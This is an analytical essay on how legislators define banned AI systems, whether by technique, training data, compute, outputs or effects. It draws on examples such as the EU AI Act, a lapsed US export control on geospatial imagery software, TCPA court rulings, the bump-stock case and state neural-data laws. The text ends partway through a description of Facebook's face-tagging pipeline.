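# Defining prohibited AI systems by their outputs, architecture or inputs

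## What a definition of a banned AI system has to do

Several governments prohibit particular kinds of artificial intelligence (AI). San Francisco barred its police from using facial recognition in 2019, and Boston followed in 2020. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans practices including social scoring, emotion tracking at work or school, and most live biometric identification by police in public places. A ban of this sort names a prohibited act, such as building, selling or using, and describes the systems it covers. That description is the legal definition, and the fact about a system that brings it under the rule is the definitional trigger. Lawmakers have used techniques, training data, computing power and behaviour as triggers, and these cover very different sets of systems.

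### One function, four bans

Suppose a legislature wants to stop software from identifying strangers: a user uploads a photograph of a passer-by and gets back a name. An architecture definition of that software would turn on its technique or internal design. An input definition would turn on what goes into making or running it, such as data, computing power, money or hardware. An output definition would turn on what it produces or can do. Invented drafts, with data and computing power kept apart, might look like this:

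| Draft | The ban applies to | Harmless systems it catches | Harmful systems it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | a neural network that learned to compare faces from labelled examples | face unlock on a phone | a matcher that learned by another method |
| Training data | a system that learned from photographs of people who had not consented | a tool that sharpens old portraits | a matcher that learned from licensed or synthetic faces |
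| Training compute | a model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations | a large chatbot that refuses to name anyone | nearly every face matcher, because they are small |
| Output | a system that returns the identity of a person in a picture without that person's involvement | a tool for naming disaster victims | a tool that follows people without naming them |

A company might train a face matcher on labelled photographs scraped from the web. The architecture, data and output drafts would all cover it. If the company retrained it on pictures of people who agreed to take part, the data draft would no longer apply. If the company also switched to a training method that needs no labels, the architecture draft would no longer apply either. The product would still identify a passer-by as easily as before, but only the output draft would cover it.

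The EU's drafters defined remote biometric identification by its output. In the European Commission's text of the AI Act, *Recital 17*, an explanatory passage, defines it as identifying people without their active involvement by comparing their biometric data with a database of people already on record, whatever technique or type of biometric data the system uses. Under the same recital, a live system with a short delay added to evade the rules still counts as "real-time".

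An output definition still has to name the right output. At least a dozen US states limit the use of facial recognition, according to Marketplace's *Police use new AI tool that can identify someone without facial features* (2025). The video analytics company Veritone sells a tool, Track, that finds people in recorded footage by body size, hair, clothing and accessories instead of faces, then assembles a timeline of their movements across cameras. MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition bans* (2025) reported that Track had 400 customers, including police departments and universities. Veritone's chief executive, Ryan Steelberg, described the idea behind it as what to do "if we're not allowed to track people's faces". It was unclear whether any department uses Track where facial recognition is banned. But Nathan Wessler of the American Civil Liberties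 Union pointed out that someone who wears the same boots, coat and backpack all winter is about as traceable this way as by face.

Track might well escape the European wording too. Another recital, in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Act, gives a broad list of biometric features, including face, gait, posture, body shape and odour. A coat is not on the list, and Track works from attributes that a user picks, so it doesn't need a database of known people. The drafters meant the definition to be purely functional, but it depends on an input, biometric data, and a system that doesn't use that input can fall outside it.

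Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025) reported that some police officers get around a ban even more simply, by asking colleagues in another jurisdiction to run the search. No definition of the system would prevent this, because the problem is whose conduct the law covers.

### From data to effect

The triggers in these examples sit at different points on one chain. A developer gathers data, chooses an architecture and spends computing power. Training turns the three into a model. Someone builds the model into a system, the system produces outputs, a person uses the outputs, and the use has effects on other people. A legal trigger can attach at any link, and real laws and proposals have used most of them:

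- **Data:** the AI Act bans the scraping of facial images to build recognition databases.
- **Architecture:** the European Commission's 2021 draft of the Act tied its definition of AI to an annex of techniques.
- **Compute:** Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025, set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.
- **Output:** an amendment to the AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), prohibits systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material.
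- **Use:** the Act's rule on live biometric identification restricts what police do with such systems and leaves their manufacture alone.
- **Effect:** the Act's ban on manipulative techniques depends on significant harm, actual or reasonably likely.

Lawyers and engineers are often unclear about the middle of the chain, where a model becomes a system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents and found no consistent boundary between the two. For today's neural networks, it proposes that a model consists of trained parameters plus the architecture needed to run them, and that a system consists of one or more models, an interface to the outside world and the configuration that connects the parts. Stored instructions, retrieval databases and most safety filters therefore belong to the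 system, though trained filters are harder to classify.

The distinction has determined what a company may sell. Clearview AI built a face search engine on images scraped from the web, which numbered more than 50 billion by 2024. Its settlement of a suit by the American Civil Liberties Union restricted access to the database of faceprints but not to the matching algorithm. Sun and colleagues recount that Clearview could still sell the algorithm without the database in the United States. The algorithm can't identify anyone by itself, but a customer with its own database needs only to connect the two.

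"Output" is also ambiguous, and three of its senses matter for a ban. It can mean the material a system produces, such as a name on a screen; the ability to produce that material, whether or not anyone has ever asked for it; or the effect on people, such as stalking or a wrongful arrest. "Output definition" here covers the first two senses. A content definition names a kind of material or behaviour the system produces, and a capability definition names a level of ability. The term excludes rules that depend on effects, which are closer to ordinary liability law, where courts usually act only after somebody has been hurt.

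A criminal case in Shanghai shows how the first two senses can lead to different results. In September 2025 a district court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion app, of producing obscene materials for profit. They had argued that the language model they licensed could already write explicit text and that the app merely exposed this ability. The court looked at what the app regularly produced and at how the developers had brought this about through system prompts (standing instructions to the model), safety settings and the design of the interaction. The defendants' argument would have counted against the model's supplier under a capability definition, but it did not excuse the app's developers under a content definition.

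A definition based on outputs is useful only if it specifies which outputs it covers. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Weitzel, 2025) collects one hundred legal and policy definitions of AI from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. About 42 percent of them refer to generating outputs, typically "predictions", "content" or "recommendations". Weitzel concludes that these words rarely exclude anything, since almost all software produces content of some kind.

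### Three tests

Triggers can be judged on three criteria. *Evasion resistance* is how much of the harmful function a developer must give up to escape the definition. *Measurability* is whether developers, regulators and courts can determine that a system meets the trigger at the time the law requires a decision. *Overbreadth* is how far a definition catches systems or uses that lawmakers did not intend to cover. The compute draft above does very well on measurability but fails badly on the other two. The output draft is much harder to evade, but someone has to decide how often a matcher must be right before it counts as one that "returns the identity" of a person.

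These tests condense a longer list. Schuett (2021), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, derived six requirements for a legal definition from EU and US law:

- It must not be over-inclusive, which follows from the principle that regulation be proportionate to its aim.
- It must not be under-inclusive, or the law will be ineffective.
- It must be precise.
- It must be understandable, in principle even to people without expert knowledge.
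- It should be practicable, so that people can apply it with little effort and with information they normally have.
- It should be flexible enough to survive technical change.

Precision and understandability matter under US constitutional law. The Supreme Court held in 1926 that a statute violates due process if people of ordinary intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning". Evasion resistance is the only test missing from the list. The closest item is under-inclusiveness, which refers to gaps that exist when a law is enacted, whereas evasion happens when developers later work around the definition deliberately.

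Schuett then scored three kinds of definition: by technical approach, by application and by capability. Definitions by technical approach were rated precise and practicable but both over- and under-inclusive, with their flexibility unknown. Definitions by capability were rated precise and flexible, but also over- and under-inclusive. Their score for precision is somewhat doubtful, because the leading example is the ability to manipulate physical objects, which a machine either has or lacks. Abilities that legislators now worry about, such as helping a novice make a weapon, come in degrees and depend on who is asking.

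Schuett proposes reducing over-inclusion by combining elements, as in a rule for "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning". This seems sensible for ordinary regulation, but in a ban, every required element also gives vendors a way to avoid the rule. In this example, a vendor could do so by changing the training method.

Lawmakers still turn to computing power because it is measurable. Developers can count training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and can estimate it before they start. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes the drawback: compute is a proxy, or easily measured substitute, for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Each step adds error. A face matcher that takes little compute can do serious harm, while a vast weather model does none.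 Even a perfect measure of matching ability would not distinguish a missing-persons unit's use of the system from a stalker's. By Goodhart's law, a measure also stops being a good one once it becomes a target, because people optimise against it.

A capability definition removes one of these layers, but it requires regulators to measure capabilities. This is far harder than counting operations and generally cannot be done until training is over.

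### Why a ban asks more of its definition than a reporting duty

Errors in the definition of a banned AI system do more harm than errors in a reporting threshold, such as the compute threshold in Executive Order 14110, which determined who had to send information to the government. If that threshold covered a harmless model, the developer only had to report on it, whereas a ban would make the developer withdraw the model or never build it, and the public would lose its benefits. Missing a dangerous system also does more harm under a ban, because the system is then legal to sell.

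Whether a definition should err toward covering too much or too little depends on the subject. Weitzel would accept over-inclusion for autonomous weapons, where the main danger is that developers design systems to avoid the rule, and under-inclusion for telemarketing, where a few unwanted calls matter less than compliance costs for every app maker. Drafters of a ban have to choose between these errors, although a reporting rule can work without that choice.

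A company that breaches the AI Act's prohibitions can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AlienChat developers went to prison, though under an ordinary obscenity law and not a ban on a kind of AI. Courts have good reason to insist on precise wording when people can be imprisoned for misreading a definition.

A definition also has to be usable at the time the ban applies. The AI Act's prohibitions apply to placing a system on the market, putting it into service or using it, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices*. By then the system exists and somebody can test it. A law against creating a system has to be applied before or during training, when there is no finished system to test. Inputs are available at that stage, but outputs mostly are not. This is probably the best reason to include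 an input in a ban, and it applies most strongly to proposals to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities.

### The case for output definitions

The argument for defining banned systems by their outputs rests on four premises:

1. The harm comes from what a system does.
2. Developers can build the same function in many ways.
3. A developer can therefore escape a definition tied to construction or inputs without reducing the harm.
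4. A developer can escape an output definition only by giving up the function.

Paul Waller, a visiting fellow at the University of Bradford, defends something close to premise 1 in *Defining artificial intelligence for regulation*. Waller argues that rules should address what people do that may harm others, whatever technology they use. The premise holds for most misuse of a finished system but is weaker when building the system causes the harm. When Italy's data protection authority suspended ChatGPT in 2023, it objected partly that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for collecting the personal data it used to train the model. Any wrong in that collection occurred before the chatbot answered anyone, so an input definition aimed at such conduct describes the harm itself rather than a proxy for it.

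History supports premise 2. In 2018 a common way to generate images was the generative adversarial network, which trains two neural networks against each other. By 2024 diffusion models, which learn to restore degraded pictures, had become the dominant method. As Weitzel observes, a ban on abusive images that named the older technique would miss equally abusive images made with the newer one. The number of available methods varies by function, and face matching has many. But if the only known method for an ability needs enormous computing power, a developer cannot switch to another, and premise 3 fails for as long as this remains true.

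Most of the problems are with premise 4. Veritone kept much of the value of face tracking while producing an output that facial recognition bans do not mention. Clearview's settlement let it sell the matcher and leave the buyer to connect a database. In both cases the harmful function largely survived without the output that the rule named. A developer may also keep an ability but hide it when a regulator tests the system. Premise 4 is therefore true only of a definition that describes the function broadly enough to cover its substitutes, applies to components as well as finished products, and comes with a test that can detect hidden abilities. Such broad wording also covers more lawful systems, which offsets some of the benefit of making the definition harder to evade.

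## Definitions by architecture or technique

An architecture definition works only if developers have no other practical way to build the harmful function. The case for output definitions assumes that they usually have another way. Four legal texts offer a way to check that assumption: the EU's AI Act, an American export control on mapping software, a 1991 statute on robocalls and a 1934 statute on machine guns. Guns are very different from AI, but a case under the machine gun statute provides the clearest ruling on what a court does when a device produces the banned result by a mechanism the law doesn't mention.

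### From a list of techniques to "infers"

The 2021 proposal for the AI Act defined an AI system in two steps. Under its Article 3(1), the software had to use at least one technique from a list in Annex I, and it had to generate outputs such as content, predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. The list had three groups:

- machine learning, including deep learning
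- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, including expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods

Oxford Law Blogs' *AI or More?* (2021) remarked that the list captured nearly every technique then known. A developer could therefore hardly escape the definition by switching techniques. But the list also no longer separated AI from other software. Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021), in *More Than Meets The AI*, asked what software isn't ultimately "logic or knowledge-based", and pointed out that a basic linear regression would qualify too. In one of their examples, a school uses an Excel macro to check whether an applicant's postcode lies in the catchment area. The macro would have counted as an AI system, and as a high-risk one because it helps decide who is admitted. They were arguing against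 the Act as a whole, and their cost estimates were disputed, but their point about scope doesn't depend on those estimates.

Governments in the Council of the EU then pushed to narrow the definition to systems that learn. AlgorithmWatch's *European Council and Commission in agreement to narrow the scope* gave the example of the French welfare agency CNAF, which assigns benefit recipients a risk score. Outsiders did not know whether its algorithm was a "learning system" in the Council's sense. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now warned that companies might replace machine learning with expert systems to avoid being covered by the law.

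The final Act has no annex of techniques. Article 3(1) covers a machine-based system, designed to work with some autonomy, that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" that can influence physical or virtual environments. The system may or may not keep learning after deployment. The law firm CMS says in *"AI systems" within the meaning of the AI Act* that lawmakers avoided naming specific technologies so that they would not have to rewrite the definition for each new one, and relied on the Act's risk categories to put few requirements on harmless systems.

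Since the list of outputs excludes so little, whether a system is covered depends almost entirely on the word "infers". Its meaning comes mostly from Recital 12, which lists machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as the techniques that make inference possible. These were two of the three groups in the old annex, and they now appear in an explanatory passage. The recital also excludes systems that run on rules "defined solely by natural persons".

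The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) describe what now falls outside:

- **Aids to optimisation:** a learned model that speeds up an established weather simulation, or one that allocates bandwidth on a satellite.
- **Basic data processing:** database queries, ordinary spreadsheets, and a dashboard that charts sales without recommending anything.
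- **Classical heuristics:** a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores positions by a fixed formula.
- **Simple prediction:** a forecast that tomorrow's temperature will equal last week's average.

The Commission excludes these systems for different reasons. The chess program never learned from data. The weather model did, but only to make an existing method faster. Simple predictors may technically be machine learning, but the Commission excludes them because of their performance. It also treats many years of established use as a sign that a system does only basic data processing. The test therefore combines technique, performance and age, so a developer can't tell from the design alone whether a system is excluded.

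Parts of the Commission's guidance are hard to reconcile. It counts "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that enable inference, yet the chess program it excludes works by search. It gives early expert systems for medical diagnosis as a prominent example of AI, but sixteen paragraphs later mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems". It also excludes linear and logistic regression as traditional optimisation methods, which leaves it unclear whether the definition covers a bank's use of logistic regression to score borrowers. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complains in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* that the guidance adds to the confusion. The guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

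### What it costs to switch

These exclusions matter for bans because the Act prohibits only practices that involve an AI system. A city might rank its residents by trustworthiness and withhold services from those at the bottom. The ban on social scoring can apply if a model learned from past records how much each factor should count, but the Act probably doesn't cover the scheme if officials chose the weights themselves and entered them in a spreadsheet, even if each resident gets the same score the model would have given.

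Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the Hertie School in Berlin, has objected to technique-based wording since the early drafts. In *The European Parliament's AI Regulation*, Haataja and Bryson (2023) warned that heavy duties encourage firms to pretend that their systems are not "intelligent". They wanted the same diligence for any system that might decide something life-changing, whether it uses Excel macros, large language models or "steam-punk clockwork". In a chapter of *Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights*, edited by Raue, von Ungern-Sternberg and colleagues (2025), Bryson again argued that a system's possible impact matters, not how it operates. Someone who is refused a loan needs enough of an explanation to check that the lender respected their rights, however the lender built the software. A simple system should be easy for its operator to defend in court.

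That last argument is a fair answer to the complaint about the school's macro, as long as the law only requires documentation and care. It fails under a ban, where a system's simplicity is no defence. But a ban has less need for a narrow definition of AI, because it names a practice. A postcode checker doesn't do social scoring, so the ban wouldn't apply to it even if it counted as AI. If the EU dropped the "AI system" requirement from its social scoring ban, the ban would mainly expand to cover hand-written points schemes, including ones that clerks run on paper. Legislators may or may not want that, but they would be deciding about the practice itself.

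The law firm Linklaters, in *EU – Guidance on “AI systems”*, suspects that this is not much of a practical worry, because the heavily regulated uses require sophisticated technology that will often clearly be an AI system, and elsewhere the question is largely academic. This seems right for face recognition. Nobody can write out by hand the rules for telling faces apart with useful accuracy, so a developer who gave up machine learning would lose most of the function. But a short formula can do a good part of the work of scoring people for benefits, credit or police attention, so a developer who switched to one would lose some accuracy but could still sort people.

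A developer can also switch without losing accuracy by training a model, copying the rules it learned into ordinary step-by-step code, and shipping only the code. A definition that required a learning component in the finished product would not have covered that code. The Commission's reading probably does, because inference can take place while developers build the system, and the copied rules were not defined by people alone. An inspector would still have to find out where the rules came from.

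### A control written for one kind of network

The American export control went to the opposite extreme from Annex I. On 6 January 2020 the US Commerce Department began to require a licence for exporting one type of software to any country except Canada. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) placed it under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 0D521. The entry covers geospatial imagery software "specially designed" for training a "Deep Convolutional Neural Network", a network that passes small learned filters across an image, to automate the analysis of imagery and point clouds. The software must do all of the following:

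1. give users a graphical interface for picking out objects, such as vehicles or houses, to collect positive and negative samples
2. even out differences of scale, colour and rotation among the positive samples
3. train the convolutional network on the samples to detect the object
4. find such objects in new imagery by matching their rotational pattern with that of the samples

The government's stated concern was that such software might give a significant military or intelligence advantage. That advantage comes from finding the vehicles, while the interface, the normalisation and the type of network describe one way a product might find them. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm advising exporters, concluded that software that does not meet every criterion is likely not covered.

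A model of another architecture doing the same job could therefore almost certainly have been exported freely. Researchers at Google published such a model, the vision transformer, in October 2020. It cuts an image into patches and learns how they relate to one another, and it matched the best convolutional networks at recognising images when it had enough training data. An exporter could also have avoided the control by keeping the convolutional network and removing the graphical interface. Hybrids with a few convolutional layers would have been harder to classify, because the entry's only technical note explains what a point cloud is and does not indicate how much of a network has to be convolutional.

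Splitting the product would have worked less well as a way to avoid the control. Wilson Sonsini warned that the control would likely cover separate pieces of software that meet the criteria when working together. Clearview's settlement had no rule about separate parts.

The narrow wording did spare most of the industry. It did not cover general tools for training image networks or mapping software that did no training. This was defensible because the control was a stopgap. Items in its classification series stay there for one year, with up to two ordinary extensions while the United States seeks agreement abroad. The United States took its proposal to the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of states that had earlier agreed on a control for intrusion software. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), the group did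 not formally convene in 2020 because of the pandemic and had too little time for the proposal in 2021. The bureau used its second extension, which ran to 6 January 2023.

After that date, the software would drop to EAR99, the catch-all class for goods that are subject to the export rules but not on the control list, unless the government reissued the control or moved it elsewhere. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, a copy of the regulation checked in June 2026, still shows the 2023 date and no amendment after January 2022. The control seems to have lapsed without anyone updating its description of the technology.

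### Judges and mechanisms

Regulators sometimes try to rescue an outdated technical definition by reading it broadly. The US Supreme Court has twice refused to go along.

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) of 1991 restricts calls from an "automatic telephone dialing system", which it defines as equipment with the capacity to store or produce numbers "using a random or sequential number generator" and to dial them. This accurately described the machines causing a nuisance at the time. Random dialling reached emergency lines, and sequential dialling could tie up every line in an office. Later callers had lists of customers' numbers, so they did not need to generate any.

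Noah Duguid received text messages from Facebook about attempts to log in to an account, although he had never had one. Facebook's system stored phone numbers linked to accounts and sent the alerts automatically. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court had to decide whether the definition's phrase about using a number generator applied only to "produce" or also to "store". All nine justices ruled for Facebook. Justice Sotomayor's opinion held that a device meets the definition only if it uses a generator to store or produce numbers. The broader reading, it observed, would cover virtually every modern mobile phone, since phones store numbers and can dial them automatically. The opinion left any updating of the definition to Congress.

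Lawyers for consumers then relied on a footnote in the opinion that mentioned equipment that uses a generator to decide the order in which it calls numbers from an existing list. In *Borden v. eFinancial* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected this argument and held that an autodialer must generate the telephone numbers themselves. A company can now send automated messages to millions of people on a list without using an autodialer in the legal sense.

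*Garland v. Cargill* (2024) is a starker example because the results were obviously alike. Federal law defines a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot "automatically" and "by a single function of the trigger". A bump stock lets a semiautomatic rifle slide back and forth. The shooter keeps the trigger finger still and pushes the rifle forward with the other hand. Recoil throws the rifle back, and the push brings it forward so the trigger hits the finger again, hundreds of times a minute. After a gunman using bump stocks killed dozens of people in Las Vegas in 2017, the federal firearms bureau reclassified the devices as machine guns.

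The Court struck the rule down by six votes to three. Justice Thomas used diagrams of the trigger assembly to show that the trigger has to reset before each shot, so each shot takes a separate function of the trigger. He added that the rifle doesn't fire automatically either, because the shooter must keep pushing. The dissenters thought that "function of the trigger" meant the shooter's one initial act. Justice Alito, in the majority, accepted that the Congress that wrote the definition would have seen no material difference between the two weapons, but the Court followed the text.

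The government had argued that this reading made the law easy to evade. Thomas answered that a law isn't useless merely because it covers less than its purpose might suggest. Evasion could be as simple as removing a part. An earlier product, the Akins Accelerator, used an internal spring to push the rifle forward, and in 2006 the bureau classified it as a machine gun. Without the spring, the shooter's arm had to do the pushing, and the bureau no longer treated such a device as a machine gun. Florida instead defined its 2018 ban by effect, covering accessories that alter a gun's rate of fire to mimic automatic fire, regardless of what happens inside the trigger.

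Under both decisions, a legislature can still write a broad definition, but it has to do so in the statute, because an agency may not be able to broaden it afterwards. A court might well read a ban on "neural networks trained on labelled faces" just as literally.

### A phrase that names no machine

The TCPA also restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice", and the Court noted in *Duguid* that its ruling did not affect this restriction. The phrase describes what the recipient hears, so it is a content definition in the terms used here. It also depends partly on origin, since a good voice clone may sound exactly like a person and is artificial only because nobody is speaking. But it excludes only live human speech and covers recordings, speech synthesis and any later technology, so a caller cannot avoid the restriction by switching from one technology to another.

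In January 2024 a robocall imitating President Biden's voice urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the primary. The following month the telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), ruled that the phrase "artificial or prerecorded voice" in the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which Congress had not amended, covers "current AI technologies that generate human voices" (quoted in Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News*, 2024). Callers who use these technologies need the recipient's prior express consent, except in emergencies or where an exemption applies.

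The ruling has less authority since *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), in which the Supreme Court held by six to three that federal district courts are not bound by the FCC's interpretations of the statute. TCPAWorld's *AI CALLS AFTER MCLAUGHLIN* (2025) maintains that AI callers still need consent. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke expects defendants to argue that a generated copy of a real person's voice isn't "artificial". Trial judges are now free to consider that argument, though it would be an odd use of the word, since the copying is what makes the voice artificial.

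Courts have begun to use that freedom on other questions. The FCC had required written consent for telemarketing calls with recorded voices, while the statute requires only "prior express consent". Duane Morris' *The Fifth Circuit Green Lights Oral Consent Under The TCPA* describes a case in which the Fifth Circuit sided with a pest control company, Sovereign Pest, and accepted oral consent. A federal court in Maryland reached the same view on 20 March 2026, according to JD Supra's *Dialing Back FCC’s Rule on Written Consent Requirement for Telemarketing Robocalls*. However, the National Consumer Law Center argues in *Supreme Court TCPA Ruling Restricts FCC’s Power* that Congress meant the FCC's regulations on artificial and prerecorded voices to have the force of law, since it told the agency to write them and let consumers sue to enforce them.

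None of these decisions concerned a cloned voice. The written-consent rule was also easier to challenge, because the FCC had added a requirement that the statute lacks, whereas its AI ruling applies the statute's own words to a new technology. *TCPA Tracker* (2026) does, however, report a Ninth Circuit decision that the statute's phrase doesn't cover a text message with a video if the recipient has to press play. A caller can avoid the restriction that way, but only by giving up an intrusive voice that starts talking when someone answers the phone.

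### Who can look inside

Architecture is about the easiest criterion for a developer to check. The code that defines a network lists its layers, and an engineer can usually tell a convolutional network from a transformer at a glance. The developer also knows the design before training starts, which matters for a ban on creating a system. Under the geospatial control, the Bureau of Industry and Security could direct licence applicants to supply detailed technical specifications. In *Cargill*, the judges could study drawings of the rifle's trigger.

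People outside the company have a much harder time telling whether a system fits such a definition. Someone who can only send a system questions sees its answers but not its layers, and two quite different designs may give similar answers. The French benefit recipients knew that they had a score but not whether a learning system had produced it. A person who gets an unwanted text can't tell from the message whether their number came from a generator or a list, so a plaintiff under the autodialer definition has to make claims about equipment that only the defendant has seen. People can recognize a recorded voice more easily, although good voice clones are making this harder.

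If a legal definition depends on how a system was developed, even full access to the product may not be enough to tell whether the system is covered. A table of weights looks the same whether officials chose the numbers or copied them from a trained model. An inspector would need the development records, which are written by the developer.

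## Definitions by the data a system takes in

Applying a definition based on data requires knowing what data went into a system, but not inspecting its layers. Legislators have the longest experience with this approach in privacy law, because they have long had to choose there between regulating the data a company collects and regulating the conclusions it draws, and most chose the data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts the use of "special categories" such as health, religion, political opinions and biometric data, and many laws elsewhere have similar lists.

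### Sensitive facts from ordinary data

Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, calls such lists a dead end in *Data Is What Data Does* (2024). The categories are arbitrary and their boundaries are unclear. More seriously, a company that may not collect a sensitive fact can often infer it from ordinary data. Companies can get around the law if it ignores inferred facts, but if it treats any data that could reveal a sensitive fact as sensitive, it covers nearly all personal data and most organisations are already breaking it.

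In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a Lithuanian requirement that officials publish declarations of interests naming their spouses or partners. The Court held that a partner's name counts as sensitive data, since it can reveal someone's sexual orientation.

Solove's best-known example of inference is the American retailer Target, which predicted which customers were pregnant from purchases such as unscented lotion, cotton balls and vitamins. Solove's *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* (2026) adds figures from research on Facebook "likes": 95 percent accuracy for race, 85 percent for party affiliation and 65 percent for drug use. These match a 2013 study by Michal Kosinski and colleagues, who measured how often a model could tell apart two random people, one from each group. Guessing would score 50 percent on that measure, so the results are strong for race and party but weak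 for drug use. Legislators would be unlikely to include "likes" on a list of restricted data.

The best reply to Solove is that people can recognise a type of data before anyone has used it, whereas harm depends on uses that haven't happened yet. A company knows when it is about to install a fingerprint reader. A regulator can check the device, and the law can require consent before the first scan. Solove points out that nobody knows in advance what AI will be able to infer, which also makes it hard to write a rule about inferences. Paul Ohm, another privacy scholar, has described how hard it is to prevent harmful inference while permitting scientific inference.

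The reply is persuasive for fingerprints, where the category is clear and the data itself is dangerous because nobody can change a stolen fingerprint. It is less persuasive where the law is mainly meant to control what a system infers from the data. Solove's alternative, regulating according to harm and risk, is mostly a rule about effects. An output definition, such as "a system that infers pregnancy", falls between an input definition and a rule about effects. It specifies the prohibited inference, and a regulator can apply it before anyone is harmed.

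### Brain signals, eye movements and typing

Recent American laws on neural data are a good test of definitions based on inputs, because they are meant to protect what people think and feel but mostly define the data by its source. Colorado and California passed such laws in 2024, Connecticut and Montana in 2025, and Vermont in 2026, according to Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* (2026). The products affected include early brain-computer interfaces and meditation headbands that record brain waves, according to the law firm Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026). The laws give people rights over the data, such as the right to refuse consent or to have it deleted, but none of them bans a product.

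Suppose a company that makes a study app wants to know when its users are anxious. It could sell them a sensor headband, track their eyes through their laptop cameras or time their keystrokes. All three methods might produce the same record, such as "anxious, 9:40 p.m."

**Colorado** defines neural data as information that comes from measuring the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord) or the peripheral nervous system (the nerves running to the rest of the body) and that a device can process. But the state protects neural data as a kind of "biological data", a category limited to data that someone uses, or intends to use, "for identification purposes". Victory (2025), in *The "Neural Data" Goldilocks Problem*, doubts that this covers many consumer products, because companies don't use neural data to identify people. The anxiety record would fall outside that category whichever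 method the app used, even the headband. A bank that checks a customer's typing rhythm at login might be covered, although it learns nothing about the customer's mood.

**California's** definition has no such limit, but it excludes anything "inferred from nonneural information". It covers the headband's readings. It almost certainly doesn't cover anxiety inferred from camera images or keystrokes, though that remains ordinary personal information under the state's general privacy act. The boundary can be odd, since a wristband that detects the electrical signals by which nerves move the fingers probably produces neural data, but a keyboard that records the same movements does not. California also applies its stricter rules for sensitive information only when a company uses the data to infer something about a person, so its law combines an input definition with a condition about use.

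The MIND Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Schumer introduced in September 2025, handles the problem better in its definitions. It defines neural data much as California does and adds a second category, "other related data", which covers biometric, physiological or behavioural information that "can be processed, analyzed, or combined with other data" to infer mental states (Congressional Record, 2025). The bill lists eye tracking as an example. It doesn't list typing, but typing is plainly behavioural information. However, the bill mainly orders the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to study both categories of data. Its only prohibition stops federal agencies from buying or operating neurotechnology that processes neural data in ways that conflict with future guidance, and that clause leaves out "other related data".

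They had some reason to, because a ban on processing everything from which a company *can* infer a mental state would cover most of the consumer internet. Shopping histories are behavioural information too, and Target inferred pregnancies from them.

The other states word their definitions differently but face the same difficulty. Montana excludes the "downstream physical effects" of neural activity, including pupil dilation and motor activity, which rules out both eye movement and typing. Connecticut covers only the central nervous system. Solove (2026), in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, criticises definitions of that kind as too narrow, and Victory doubts that anyone can cleanly separate central from peripheral nervous system data, because the two systems are interlinked. Including the peripheral system would make the definition too broad, since almost every bodily movement involves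 it, and even moving a computer mouse could generate neural data. The claim that data types are easy to identify in advance is much less true of neural data than of fingerprints.

The Neurorights Foundation's *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (2026) defends the narrow definitions. It recommends that legislators leave out inferred data, and cites a 2025 American Medical Association policy that treats such data as a separate category with its own regulatory needs. The foundation says that different corporate interests oppose regulating each kind of biosensor data, and that the first four states considered and rejected a broader approach. California's narrow bill passed both chambers with no votes against. This is a strong argument that narrow bills are easier to pass. The foundation also argues that nonneural data is "much less sensitive", which is harder to accept because, as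 Victory observes, heart rate, breathing, perspiration and speech together may reveal an emotional state at least as well as a direct measurement of the nervous system.

Such inferences are also often wrong. *From cognitive screening to digital phenotyping*, a review of ways to detect cognitive decline, warns that glasses, lighting and fatigue affect eye tracking, while pain, medication and device habits affect typing. A wrong inference, such as reading the effect of new glasses as anxiety, can still cause trouble for the person it describes. *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from*, a 2026 opinion piece in the neuroscience magazine *The Transmitter*, proposes regulating neurodata by its use instead, partly to spare basic researchers from rules aimed at commercial use.

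### A face scan that identifies nobody

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA) appears to define its scope purely by data type. A company needs written permission to obtain a "biometric identifier", which the statute defines as a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint or a scan of hand or face geometry. The statute doesn't expressly require that the scan be able to identify anyone.

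Clayton Zellmer never used Facebook, but friends uploaded photographs of him. Facebook's Tag Suggestions feature processed such photographs in four stages:

1. It detected a face and cropped the image.
2. It centred and scaled the face.
3. It turned the result into a "face signature", a string of numbers representing that image.
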